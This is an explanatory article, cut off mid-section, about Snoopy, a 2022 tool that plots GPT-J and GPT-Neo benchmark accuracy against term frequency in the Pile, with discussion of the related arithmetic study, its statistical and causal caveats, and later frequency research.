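# Snoopy: a tool for comparing language model accuracy with word frequency in pretraining data

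## The 2022 arithmetic study that led to Snoopy

Snoopy is a web tool that plots how accurately a language model answers test questions containing a given word or number against how often that word or number occurs in the text the model learned from. Yasaman Razeghi, Raja Sekhar Reddy Mekala, Robert Logan, Matt Gardner and Sameer Singh presented it at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, in the December 2022 demonstrations paper *Snoopy*. The tool grew out of an arithmetic study by four of the five, a group centred on the University of California, Irvine.

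A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this in pretraining, a long first round of training on a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Researchers measure a model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Each question is called an instance, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of instances the model gets right.

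Before 2020, a model usually needed further training on thousands of examples of a task to do well on that task's benchmark. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) skipped this training with OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model a prompt with some solved examples followed by an unsolved question, and let it continue the text. This method is called few-shot prompting, where each solved example is a "shot", and it leaves the model itself unchanged. With it, GPT-3 scored 100% on adding two-digit numbers and 80.2% on three-digit ones.

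A score like that is harder to interpret than it looks, because GPT-3's training corpus included a good part of the web, including arithmetic problems. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compared accuracy on very common numbers with accuracy on less common ones. Long multiplication works the same way for 23 as for 24, so a pupil who has learned it gains nothing from having seen 24 more often in print. If a model does much better on the numbers that appear most often in its corpus, that is at least a reason to doubt that it used a general method.

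The comparison requires counting how often each number appears in the training text, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's. EleutherAI, a research group formed in 2020 to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, had published both its models and their training text. The study used three of its 2021 models: GPT-Neo-1.3B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J-6B. The number in each name is the model's count of parameters (adjustable values), in billions. EleutherAI trained all three on the Pile, 825 GiB of text that Gao, Biderman and colleagues assembled from 22 sources (*The Pile*, 2021), including web pages, medical papers, books, computer code, court opinions, film subtitles and the Enron emails. The training text had plenty of arithmetic, since it included 7.75 GiB of mathematics problems in question form, which Gao and colleagues added in the hope of making models better at mathematics.

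### Eleven sets of questions

Two of the study's eleven datasets tested addition and multiplication with questions such as "What is 23 times 18?". Two more used the same problems but replaced the operator with "#", so the model had to infer from solved examples whether to add or multiply. The other seven tested conversions between units of time, ranging from minutes-to-seconds to decades-to-years. Razeghi and colleagues expected the conversions to be easier than two-digit multiplication because each conversion dataset always uses the same multiplier, such as 60 for hours-to-minutes.

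Both operands in the arithmetic questions run from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 questions for each of the four arithmetic datasets. The conversion datasets have 100 questions each, except minutes to seconds, which has 79. The researchers tested GPT-J-6B with 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 solved examples in the prompt. For each setting, they picked the examples at random five times and averaged the results, so that the score depended less on which examples were picked.

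### The performance gap

A term, here, is a number or a unit of time in a question, and its frequency is the number of times it occurs in the Pile. For multiplication the procedure starts with one number, say 23. The researchers counted its occurrences, put every question with 23 as an operand to the model, and averaged the accuracy. They did the same for the other ninety-nine numbers and ranked all hundred by their counts. The performance gap is then

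$$\Delta(\Omega) = \mathrm{Acc}(\Omega_{>90\%}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\Omega_{<10\%})$$

where Ω is the set of numbers with their counts and accuracies, Ω>90% is the most frequent tenth, Ω<10% is the least frequent tenth, and Acc is the mean accuracy over a tenth. A gap of zero means that common and less common numbers fare equally well.

With two shots, GPT-J-6B got 25.5% of the two-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy was 69.2 points higher on the ten most frequent numbers than on the ten least frequent. Because accuracy can't go above 100% or below 0%, the top ten must have averaged at least 69.2% and the bottom ten at most 30.8%. For the overall score to be 25.5%, the ninety numbers outside the top ten must have averaged only about 17% to 21%. The overall score is therefore far below the model's accuracy on the ten most frequent numbers and a bit above its average accuracy on the rest.

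Even the least frequent of the hundred numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, and all hundred are among the 200 most common numbers there.

The researchers also counted pairs of terms within five words of each other. The 2-shot gap for multiplication grew to 83.9 points when they ranked questions by how often the two operands occur together, and to 87.0 points when they ranked them by how often an operand occurs near the correct answer.

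GPT-J-6B did much better on addition, scoring 80.6% with two shots. The gap between the most and least frequent tenths of numbers was still 29.2 points, so accuracy on the least frequent tenth was at most 70.8%.

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), an earlier version of the study by the same four researchers, has different figures that people still quote. It used 5,000 questions per arithmetic dataset, because the second operand ran only from 1 to 50. It also split the corpus into countable units at white space, while the final version used a slightly modified tokenizer from spaCy, a text-processing library. The early version reports 2-shot accuracy of 35.9% for multiplication, with a gap of 77.6, and 88.2% for addition, with a gap of 16.8. Accuracy fell in the final version, presumably because larger second operands make the questions harder. The gaps moved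 in opposite directions, and the change matters more for addition, which looked fairly robust in the early figures and looks less so in the final ones.

The gaps for individual conversions are rough numbers. GPT-J-6B's accuracy on the conversions is identical in both versions, but some of the gaps differ by around ten points. For example, the gap for months to weeks at 16 shots went from 43.4 to 54.0. A tenth of a 100-question dataset is ten questions, so a recount that moves one or two of them into or out of the top or bottom tenth is enough to change the gap by that much.

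### More shots, smaller models

The table shows GPT-J-6B's 2-shot and 16-shot results from the paper's final version, with accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points. The arithmetic gaps are based on how often a single number occurs, and the conversion gaps are based on how often the number and the starting unit occur together.

| Dataset | Accuracy, 2 shots | Gap, 2 shots | Accuracy, 16 shots | Gap, 16 shots |
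|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 25.5 | 69.2 | 25.4 | 64.1 |
| Addition | 80.6 | 29.2 | 83.9 | 17.9 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 2.0 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 21.1 |
| Addition with "#" | 5.2 | 11.3 | 15.1 | 17.2 |
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 87.5 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Days to hours | 12.1 | 26.0 | 43.3 | 67.7 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 44.0 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
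| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 9.0 | 84.5 | 54.0 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 47.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Without any solved examples, the model's accuracy was only 1.6% on addition and 2.6% on multiplication. With two examples, its accuracy on addition rose to 80.6%. Further examples made little difference on plain arithmetic but improved accuracy a lot on most of the conversions.

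Between 2 and 16 shots, the gap rises clearly in six of the eleven datasets, stays level in one and falls in four, including both plain arithmetic tasks. Razeghi and colleagues describe this as a general rise with some exceptions, which is a generous summary. They interpret the rise as a sign that the model improves mainly on questions whose terms are already common. This fits some conversions well. In converting months to weeks, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 84.5%, while accuracy on the least frequent tenth of questions cannot have exceeded 46%.

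Converting decades to years was the only task where the gap disappeared. At eight shots, GPT-J-6B scored 99.6% with a gap of zero. The researchers suggest that the model can generalise on this task because it only has to append a "0", but they acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing. The zero gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because at 99.6% overall accuracy the gap could not exceed four points even if every mistake fell in the least frequent tenth.

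The "#" datasets have the opposite problem. GPT-J-6B never exceeded 5.2% on hidden multiplication, and its best score on hidden addition was 21.8%, with four shots, compared with 86.2% for the same sums written with the word "plus". It mostly failed to infer what the symbol meant. It was still more accurate on common numbers, and the researchers suspected some form of pattern matching.

To test the effect of size, they repeated the plain arithmetic with the two GPT-Neo models at 2 and 8 shots. The smaller models were less accurate, and their correct answers again clustered on the frequent numbers, though accuracy depended on frequency much less than in GPT-J-6B. The smaller gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers doesn't show that these models are more robust, since a model that gets everything wrong has a gap of zero. The gap has to be read alongside the model's accuracy. The largest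 model tested had 6 billion parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion, so the comparison gives little idea of what happens in much larger models.

### Memorised answers and leaked questions

For the final version, the researchers added a test of whether GPT-J-6B had simply memorised the common sums. UC Irvine's April 2022 news item on the early version, *Machine Learning ‘Street Talk’ Podcast Features Reality Check*, had raised the possibility that models do well on reasoning tasks because they have memorised the dataset. The researchers counted how often both operands and the answer occur close together in the Pile, and found that accuracy rises with that count too. They then removed the triples the model had most likely memorised, which were those on which it did best, with average accuracy above 85%. Accuracy on the remaining questions still depended heavily on how common the single numbers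 and the pairs of operands were.

So memorised sums probably don't fully explain the results. But the test uses high accuracy as a proxy for memorisation, so it could keep some memorised sums and exclude some that the model calculated. The researchers say identifying memorised instances is "not trivial", and they make no causal claim about frequency.

Earlier checks for overlap between benchmark and corpus would not have caught the effect. Brown and colleagues had meant to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's corpus, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead they made a "clean" version of each benchmark by dropping every instance that shared a run of 13 words, a 13-gram, with the corpus (for shorter instances, the whole text had to match). On most benchmarks, the clean score barely differed from the full one. For arithmetic, they searched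 the corpus for their three-digit problems and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall.

That is decent evidence that GPT-3 had not memorised those particular sums. Razeghi and colleagues object that both checks look for exact phrases or long matches, while accuracy in their own study varied with the frequency of a single number. An occurrence of 24 in a date or a price counts as much towards that frequency as one in a multiplication table. Dropping the leaked questions doesn't help either, because the clean set can have much the same mix of common and rare numbers as the full set, so the model can get the same score on both even if its accuracy depends on frequency.

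Two-digit sums also differ from the three-digit sums that Brown and colleagues searched for, because a large corpus can contain a far bigger share of the two-digit ones. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, compared with a million below 1,000.

Razeghi and colleagues concluded that nobody should interpret a reasoning score without looking at the pretraining corpus. Following that advice was expensive in 2022, and in their paper on Snoopy they give two reasons. Someone has to count terms in about 800 GB of text, for which they rented a computing cluster from Amazon. Someone also has to run the model, and even GPT-J-6B needs graphics processors with a lot of memory. In the arithmetic study, they asked each of 10,000 questions with five selections of examples, which took 50,000 queries for one dataset at one number of shots. They built Snoopy so that other researchers wouldn't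 have to repeat this work, doing the counting and querying in advance and putting the results behind a web page.

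## How Snoopy turns corpus counts into a plot

Snoopy stores how often each term occurs in the Pile and which benchmark questions each model answered correctly. When a user picks a dataset and a model, the web page combines the term counts with the model's results and draws a chart with one point per term.

### Counting words in the Pile

Counting words requires a rule for where each word begins and ends. Razeghi and colleagues used spaCy's English tokenizer, which cuts text into words, numbers and punctuation marks, called tokens. It first splits the text at white space, then goes through the pieces from left to right, checking each against a list of exceptions and splitting off punctuation at the start, end or middle. For example, it splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", keeps "U.K." whole, and splits "$1" into "$" and "1".

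How a program handles punctuation matters a lot when it counts numbers. If it splits text only at white space, "24", "24," and "$24" are different strings, and a count of "24" leaves out the other two. Razeghi and colleagues split text this way in the early version of the arithmetic study, so its counts can differ from Snoopy's. The ranking of numbers by count can differ too, since some numbers appear next to punctuation more often than others.

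The researchers then dropped stop words, which are very common words such as "at" and "for" that say little about what a text is about. There is no agreed list of stop words. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compared 52 English lists, which ranged from 24 to 988 words. Together they contained 2,066 different words, only 64 of which were on more than 80% of the lists. Some quite frequent words, including "great" and "time", were on fewer than a tenth of them.

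Razeghi and colleagues don't name the stop word list they used. Stop lists usually include pronouns, and Snowball's *An English stop word list* begins with them, yet the example plots in the Snoopy paper include points for "he" and "she". Either the team used an unusual list or the tool treats user-requested words differently. If a common word is missing from a default plot, the stop list may be the reason.

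To save memory, the team also dropped every token that occurs fewer than 100 times in the Pile. This doesn't affect the arithmetic plots, where even the rarest number occurs millions of times. It could affect a trivia benchmark, because surnames below the cut-off get no point on the default plot, and one might expect a model to do badly on such obscure names.

Snoopy has counts for single terms and for pairs of terms that occur within a window of five tokens. Memory was a concern because 100,000 different terms can form about 5 billion pairs, though most would never occur. The arithmetic study ignores the order of terms in a pair, so 23 with 18 has the same count as 18 with 23. That study also counts triples, but Razeghi and colleagues describe only single terms and pairs for Snoopy.

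The counting ran on Elastic MapReduce, a rented Amazon service that divides a job among many computers. This works well for counting words because each machine can count its own share of the text, and then the totals only need to be added together.

### Scoring the models in advance

To measure a model's accuracy on questions that contain a word such as "copper", Snoopy needs the model's result on each question, not just the single percentage normally reported as a benchmark score. For the language benchmarks, Razeghi and colleagues produced these results with the lm-evaluation-harness, EleutherAI's software for running many benchmarks on a model in a uniform way. The arithmetic and conversion tasks come from their earlier study.

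Snoopy is fast because it stores results, so it can draw a plot by looking up and averaging values without running a language model. For multiplication, Snoopy offers three models and three numbers of shots, and running all nine combinations at the arithmetic study's scale would take 450,000 queries.

However, users can view only the data the team has stored, so they can't plot results for a newer model or their own benchmark. They also can't change the wording of the prompt. The arithmetic study asked every multiplication question in the form "What is 23 times 18?", so users can't check whether "23 × 18" would give a similar plot.

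In 2022 the team planned to add more tasks and, eventually, all the models trained on the Pile. Those models could share the existing counts, but a model trained on a different corpus would need a new count as well as new scores.

### From questions to points

Snoopy combines the two sets of results by matching terms to questions. In the arithmetic and conversion tasks, only the numbers count as terms, because the rest of the wording is the same throughout a dataset. For example, the word "times" appears in all 10,000 multiplication questions, so its point on the plot would only show the model's overall accuracy.

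In the language benchmarks, every word in a question counts as a term unless the stop list or the 100-occurrence cut-off excludes it. A user interested in particular words, such as country names, can upload them as a CSV file (a table in plain text) and plot only those. The upload changes which terms appear on the plot, but not the questions or the model's answers.

Each term *t* then becomes one point. Its horizontal position is the number of times *t* occurs in the Pile. Its height is

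$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{i \in D_t} c_i$$

where $D_t$ is the set of instances that contain *t*, $|D_t|$ is the number of those instances, and $c_i$ is 1 if the model got instance *i* right and 0 if it got it wrong. If the model saw the same question several times with different solved examples, $c_i$ can be the share of correct answers.

This example uses an invented benchmark of four yes-or-no questions and invented model results. The user has uploaded the terms "river", "copper" and "otter".

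| Instance | Terms in it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Can an otter cross a river? | otter, river | wrong |
| B. Does copper sink in a river? | copper, river | right |
| C. Does a river flow uphill? | river | right |
| D. Can an otter bite through copper? | otter, copper | wrong |

"River" is in A, B and C, and the model got two of those right, so the height of its point is 67%. "Copper" is in B and D, with one right, which gives 50%. "Otter" is in A and D, both wrong, which gives 0%. Suppose "river" occurs 9 million times in the corpus, "copper" 2 million times and "otter" 100,000 times. The plot then has these three points:

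| Term | Frequency (invented) | Instances | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| otter | 100,000 | A, D | 0% |
| copper | 2,000,000 | B, D | 50% |
| river | 9,000,000 | A, B, C | 67% |

Three of the four instances each count toward two terms. The model's single mistake on A lowers the points for both "otter" and "river", even if only one of those words caused the mistake. The double counting also means that a user can't read the overall benchmark score off the plot. The model got two of the four instances right (50%), but the three points average 39%.

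The same thing happens in the real multiplication plot. The number 23 is an operand in 199 of the 10,000 questions. It comes first in 100 and second in 100, but 23 times 23 is in both groups. Its point therefore averages results on about 199 questions, nearly all of which also count towards another number's point.

When a user switches from single terms to co-occurrence counts, the horizontal axis shows how often two terms appear near each other in the Pile. Each average then covers far fewer questions. In the invented benchmark, "otter" and "river" occur together only in A. In two-digit multiplication, 23 and 18 occur together in just two questions, 23 times 18 and 18 times 23.

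### The curve through ten bands

A plot of a language benchmark can have so many points that it's hard to judge a trend by eye, so Snoopy adds a curve. To draw it, Snoopy divides the instances into ten equal groups by term frequency, takes the mean accuracy in each group, and joins the means with straight lines. If the curve rises from left to right, the model did better on questions with more common terms.

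In the plots for plain arithmetic, the height difference between the two ends of the curve is essentially the performance gap from the earlier study, which compared the top and bottom tenths of terms. The two measures agree because every number appears in the same number of questions. In a language benchmark, one word may appear in hundreds of questions and another in only one, so averaging over questions can give a different result from averaging over words.

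Razeghi and colleagues describe an average over instances. Suppose "river" and "copper" from the invented benchmark fell into the same band. Together they have five entries, counting B once for each word, and three are right, so the band's mean is 60%. Averaging the two words' accuracies would instead give 58%. The difference is small here but could be much larger in a band where one word accounts for most of the questions.

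### What a user can choose

The choice of models and shots depends on the type of task. The table shows the options that Razeghi and colleagues list.

| Type of task | Datasets | Models | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | Addition, multiplication, both again with "#" as the operator, seven time conversions | GPT-Neo-1.3B, GPT-Neo-2.7B, GPT-J-6B | 2, 4, 8 |
| Commonsense reasoning | COPA, HellaSwag, PIQA | GPT-J-6B | 2, 4, 8 |
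| Language understanding | CoLA, MNLI, MRPC, QNLI | GPT-J-6B | 2, 4, 8 |
| Question answering | ARC, LogiQA, OpenbookQA | GPT-J-6B | 2, 4, 8 |

The language benchmarks cover a range of subjects and skills. PIQA, for example, is about how to do everyday physical tasks, CoLA is about whether a sentence is grammatical, and ARC consists of school science questions. The paper's worked examples include four more datasets: CommitmentBank, SST (sentiment in film reviews), TriviaQA and WNLI. With the eleven numerical datasets, that makes 25, which fits the team's description of "more than 20".

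Users can compare the effect of frequency across model sizes only on the numerical tasks, because the other benchmarks have results only for GPT-J-6B. The menus also omit the 0-shot and 16-shot settings, so users can't use Snoopy to check the arithmetic study's results for those settings.

Most of the other features help users examine particular words. A user can highlight chosen terms on a plot, as the team did with 11, 12, 23 and 24 for multiplication. Users can also show several datasets on one chart to see whether a word associated with high accuracy in one benchmark is also associated with it in another. A separate option pools the selected datasets and gives the model's average accuracy for each chosen word. The team's case study uses both options to compare "he" with "she" on SST, TriviaQA and WNLI.

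Snoopy can also show a random sample of the questions behind a plot, along with the model's results on them. Optional highlighting marks frequent terms in red and rare ones in blue. Reading the sample is probably the quickest way to notice that a point on the plot is based on a few odd questions, or that the term being counted has little to do with what makes them difficult. The charts use Plotly, a web charting library, so users can zoom in, rescale the axes and download the result.

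The team put Snoopy on the website of UC Irvine's language-technology researchers. The Snoopy paper links to the tool's web page but not to its code. In the preprint of the arithmetic study, Razeghi and colleagues promised to release their code and frequency statistics. The final version links to a public repository for the code and refers readers to Snoopy for a demonstration of all the experiments.

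## What the plots can and cannot tell an evaluator

Razeghi and colleagues wanted evaluators to use Snoopy's plots alongside ordinary benchmark scores. Software such as the lm-evaluation-harness reports how many questions a model got right, and they propose adding statistics about the model's pretraining data. In the preprint of their arithmetic study, they suggest reporting the performance gap in future evaluations, perhaps leaving out terms below some minimum count. The final version omits that suggestion but keeps a stricter demand that nobody claim a model can reason before showing that its results are robust to the effect of pretraining.

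Razeghi and colleagues add that a gap of zero may be necessary for such a claim but is probably not sufficient. It isn't sufficient because a program that looked up every product in a stored table would score 100% with a gap of zero, without calculating anything. It is less clear that a gap of zero is necessary. A person who can multiply is still more likely to make a mistake on 87 times 96 than on 3 times 20, and 87 and 96 are presumably less common in print than 3 and 20, so that person would also have a gap above zero.

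In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating Foundational Models Using Insights From Their Pretraining Data*, which includes Snoopy, Razeghi (2024) argues more broadly that evaluators need to know what was in the training data to interpret benchmark scores. Models often do very well on benchmarks but fail at trivial reasoning tasks. Razeghi finds the same mix of strong benchmark results and basic failures in the last part of the thesis, which covers how models that handle both images and text reason about charts. In a November 2024 talk with the same title, Razeghi cautioned against "overly optimistic interpretations" of benchmark results. That caution applies even if word frequency is a proxy for something else.

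In a tweet quoted in UC Irvine's news item, Jeff Dean of Google described the arithmetic study's result as a correlation between accuracy and term frequency. This was more accurate than the accounts of some early readers, who took the study to have shown much more. Machine Learning Street Talk (2022), a podcast that interviewed Razeghi and Singh, told its audience that language models do well on reasoning tasks only because they memorise the dataset. According to the same news item, one of the hosts said that the paper "proves it's not doing reasoning".

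### "He" and "she" in film reviews

One of the Snoopy paper's two demonstrations of the tool is a multiplication plot for GPT-J-6B with two shots, where accuracy rises with frequency as it did in the arithmetic study. The plot confirms that the tool works, but it isn't independent evidence of the effect, because Snoopy's arithmetic results come from that study.

The other is a five-step case study of the same model, again with two shots, on SST, TriviaQA and WNLI. The user selects the three datasets, then highlights "he", "she", "man" and "woman" on their plots. GPT-J-6B was much more accurate on SST reviews containing "he" than on those containing "she", while the other two datasets showed no such difference. The user then compares the average accuracies for "he" and "she" directly, reads a random sample of questions, and redraws the plots with co-occurrence counts.

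Razeghi and colleagues don't explain the SST result. Their text also doesn't give the size of the difference, the number of reviews containing each word, or a significance test, which would estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

Term frequency can't fully explain why the model does better with "he" on SST. Each word's count in the Pile is the same whether the test is SST or TriviaQA, so if frequency alone caused the difference, it should have appeared in the other datasets too. Unless the difference is just noise, something about the SST reviews, or about how the model handles them, must also play a part.

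Noise is a real possibility when a word appears in few questions. If a model's accuracy is *p* and a word appears in *n* questions, the standard error of the word's average (its typical chance variation) is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a word appears in 20 questions and the model's accuracy on them is 80%, the standard error of that accuracy is about 9 points. The accuracies for two such words would differ by 20 points or more about one time in nine, even if the model handled both words equally well. With 200 questions per word, a difference that large would almost never happen by chance. Without the number of questions per word, a reader can't tell which case is closer to the SST result.

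Looking at many words makes chance findings more likely. If a user compares "he" with "she" in three datasets, and each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Four words form six pairs, so comparing every pair in all three datasets takes 18 comparisons, which would raise the risk to about 60% if they were independent. They aren't quite independent, since a review containing both "he" and "man" counts towards both words, but the risk still rises with more comparisons. A default plot of a language benchmark can show far more than four words, and some of them will stand out by chance.

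Even a difference that isn't noise could arise because the correct answers are distributed differently across the two groups. SST asks whether a review is positive or negative. Suppose 80% of the reviews with "he" were positive, but only 55% of those with "she". A model that always answered "positive" would score 25 points higher on the reviews with "he", even though its answers didn't depend on either word. A model that merely favored "positive" could show a smaller gap for the same reason.

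Researchers had documented such shortcuts in many benchmarks before Snoopy appeared. In the arithmetic study, Razeghi and colleagues cite several examples, including telltale words in tests of logical inference and gender cues in tests of what a pronoun refers to. They also cite a 2021 paper in which Gardner, Singh and others argued on theoretical grounds that large datasets almost certainly contain such shortcuts. Snoopy's sample of questions is the obvious place to look for one, but the example in the Snoopy paper comes from TriviaQA, where the two pronouns didn't differ, rather than SST, where they did.

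It is also unclear where the frequencies for "he" and "she" came from, since both are normally stop words and the team dropped stop words while counting. A user can add the words by hand, but placing them on the plot still requires stored counts. This matters only for attempts to link the accuracy difference to frequency, because the accuracy comparison itself uses no counts.

### Whole curves for language benchmarks

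The curve through all the words in a benchmark is less affected by chance than a single point, but common and rare words differ in more than frequency. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that a word's log frequency has a correlation of −0.49 with its length in letters and −0.64 with its concreteness, so common words tend to be shorter and more abstract. If a model is more accurate on questions about abstract things, its curve will rise with frequency even if frequency itself makes no difference. That study could adjust its other measures for frequency before comparing them, but a Snoopy plot shows frequency and accuracy with no such adjustment.

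A rising curve also means different things for different tasks. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the birthdays of public figures. The model got 99% right for the people whose names occurred most often in a web corpus and 23% for those whose names occurred least. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a model without internet access can only know the ones it has read. A steep curve on a trivia test may therefore only show which facts the model had a good chance to learn, and it is little evidence about reasoning. In multiplication, by contrast, the model could in principle calculate an answer it had never seen.

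### Why common numbers may be easier

Noise is less of a concern for multiplication, because each number appears in 199 questions and the standard error of its average accuracy is at most about 3.5 percentage points. But the common numbers may also be easier to multiply. Multiplying by 0, 1 or 10 takes almost no work, and small or round numbers tend to be common in ordinary text. A model with a general but unreliable method would also do better on these numbers.

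Psychologists have the same difficulty explaining why people answer small multiplications faster than large ones. *A Rule-Based Computational Model of Cognitive Arithmetic* (2017) suggests that practice may be the reason. It simulated a learner going through multiplication tables, stopping each time at a randomly chosen point. Small numbers came up more often because every table starts with them, and the simulated response times showed the same advantage for small numbers as human response times. So in people too, an advantage for small numbers could reflect easier calculation, more practice or both.

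A number's size is also confounded with how it is tokenized. Models process text in tokens, and a long number may take several. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a study of school mathematics word problems, scores each question by how many digits its numbers have, because long numbers are split into more tokens and are probably rarer in training data. The researchers used this score to check whether altered versions of a problem were still harder after accounting for large numbers. But the score deliberately combines splitting and rarity, so it can't separate their effects.

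The arithmetic study's best evidence that number size doesn't explain every difference in accuracy is its comparison of 23 with 24. GPT-J-6B was over 20 points more accurate on 24, the more common number. Size can't account for this gap because the two numbers are almost the same size. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the gap is at least about four standard errors.

But 23 is also prime, while 24 has eight divisors. The number 24 appears in small multiplication tables as 3 times 8 and 4 times 6, and people multiply by it to convert days to hours. In long multiplication, 24 has no advantage over 23, so the result counts against the idea that the model used that method reliably. It doesn't rule out shortcuts through factors, such as multiplying by 6 and then by 4. The same problem affects the other numbers the team highlights on its multiplication plot, 11 and 12, since 11 is prime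 and 12 has six divisors.

A better test would use many pairs of neighbouring numbers. *Embers of Autoregression* did something similar with a different task, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the letters or words in lists of up to 100 items. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the correct number's frequency in a web corpus than with its size. For GPT-4 counting words, for example, the rank correlation was 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size. The researchers also compared accuracy on numbers at least twice as common as the two numbers on either side with accuracy on those neighbours. The common numbers and their neighbours had the same average size, but both models did much better on the common numbers.

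This is good evidence that frequency, or something other than size that correlates with it, mattered for those models. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of GPT-J-6B's multiplication, partly because the common number in the counting task was the answer. A model that fails to count the items and guesses a common number such as 50 will be right whenever the list has 50 items. Snoopy's single-number plots use the frequency of numbers in the question, where such guessing doesn't directly help. *Embers of Autoregression* found that input frequency had a small or inconsistent effect in most of its other tasks, and it cites the 2022 arithmetic study as a case where the effect was large.

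A user could try a rough version of the neighbour test in Snoopy by highlighting only prime numbers. Unlike 37, 31 appears in dates, so it is probably more common, and the model can't break either number into smaller factors. If GPT-J-6B still did much better on common primes than on rarer ones of similar size, the explanation based on factors would look weaker.

Results from other models have been mixed. *Tokenization counts* (2024) looked for frequency effects in GPT-3.5's addition errors. OpenAI hadn't released the training data, so the researchers estimated each token's frequency from its rank in the model's tokenizer. When GPT-3.5 made an error, it was slightly more likely to give a common token. But among 77 answers with a digit off by one, it picked the most common candidate only 24 times. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's presumably larger size could explain the contrast with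 GPT-J-6B. Their frequency measure was also much cruder than counting tokens in the corpus.

By 2026, researchers were treating frequency as something to control for in experiments on other questions. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites the arithmetic study for this purpose, along with work on how models split numbers. If common numbers get better results, an experiment that compares numeric answers has to allow for that, whether or not frequency is the cause.

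Razeghi and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that GPT-J-6B might know how to multiply but fail to recognise the rarer numbers well enough to apply the method. They reply that recognising numbers is part of numerical reasoning, so a model that can't recognise them still lacks the skill. That is fair if an evaluator only wants to know whether the model is reliable, but less so if the evaluator wants to find out what went wrong. The researchers also doubt that recognition was the problem, because the model had seen even the rarest numbers millions of times. This second reply is stronger, but it doesn't explain why a number seen millions of times would need more exposure. One possible explanation is that the total count is a proxy for something narrower, such as how often the number appears in multiplications.

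### From correlation to cause

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) call the arithmetic study's findings correlational. Razeghi and colleagues had already said in the study's preprint that they make no causal claim and may have missed confounders, which are other factors related to both frequency and accuracy. They repeat this in the final version, and the Snoopy paper presents the tool as a means of "exploratory analysis". The titles of the arithmetic study and the Snoopy paper are less careful. One uses "impact" and the other "effect", which may have encouraged readers to interpret the findings as causal.

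Elazar and colleagues also describe a way to estimate causes without retraining a model. The researcher draws a diagram of what is assumed to influence what, uses it to identify the confounders, and compares cases where the confounders are equal. In the standard formula,

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

*X* is the suspected cause, *Y* is the outcome and *Z* is the confounder. The left side is the probability of *Y* if someone set *X* from outside. The right side takes the probability of *Y* at each value of *Z* and averages these probabilities, weighted by how common each value of *Z* is.

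Suppose a multiplication test uses 100 numbers and size is the only confounder. In these invented results, size determines accuracy and frequency makes no difference:

| Group | Common numbers | Rare numbers | Accuracy in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 | 4 | 90% |
| Large | 24 | 56 | 30% |

The 40 common numbers average 54% and the 60 rare ones 34%, so a plot of accuracy against frequency would rise by 20 points. The formula instead compares common and rare numbers within each size group, then weights each group by its share of all the numbers. Small numbers make up a fifth of the total, so both averages become 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, and the difference disappears.

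Elazar and colleagues applied this kind of adjustment to factual questions, such as where a person was born. Across 32 models, they found that co-occurrence counts influenced the answers. Their estimates depend on the diagram, which they drew themselves over several rounds of discussion. For arithmetic, a researcher would have to decide whether to include size, divisibility, the number of tokens and perhaps other factors in the diagram.

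The real data may not allow the comparison either. The invented table has four small numbers that are rare, but in the Pile every single-digit number may well be among the common ones. The formula can't be applied without rare small numbers to compare with the common ones, and a larger corpus with the same pattern wouldn't help. A researcher who could change the training text could avoid the problem by making some small numbers rare. Razeghi and colleagues recommend both causal analysis and interventions during training, though Elazar and colleagues considered retraining "highly impractical" for models and corpora of this size.

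## Later tests by counting, rewording and retraining

Snoopy compares common terms with rare ones within one corpus, so when accuracy rises with frequency, the cause could be some other difference between the terms. Later researchers tried to narrow down the cause by counting longer sequences, rewording the questions or changing the training text. They used their own counts and models rather than Snoopy's.

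### Counting sequences of any length

A Snoopy user can look up only the words and nearby pairs whose counts the team stored. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed that restriction with a search engine that counts any run of tokens in a corpus, however long. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For a corpus consisting only of "the cat saw the dog", the list looks like this:

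| Place in the list | Text from that position onward | Position in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat saw the dog | 2 |
| 2 | dog | 5 |
| 3 | saw the dog | 3 |
| 4 | the cat saw the dog | 1 |
| 5 | the dog | 4 |

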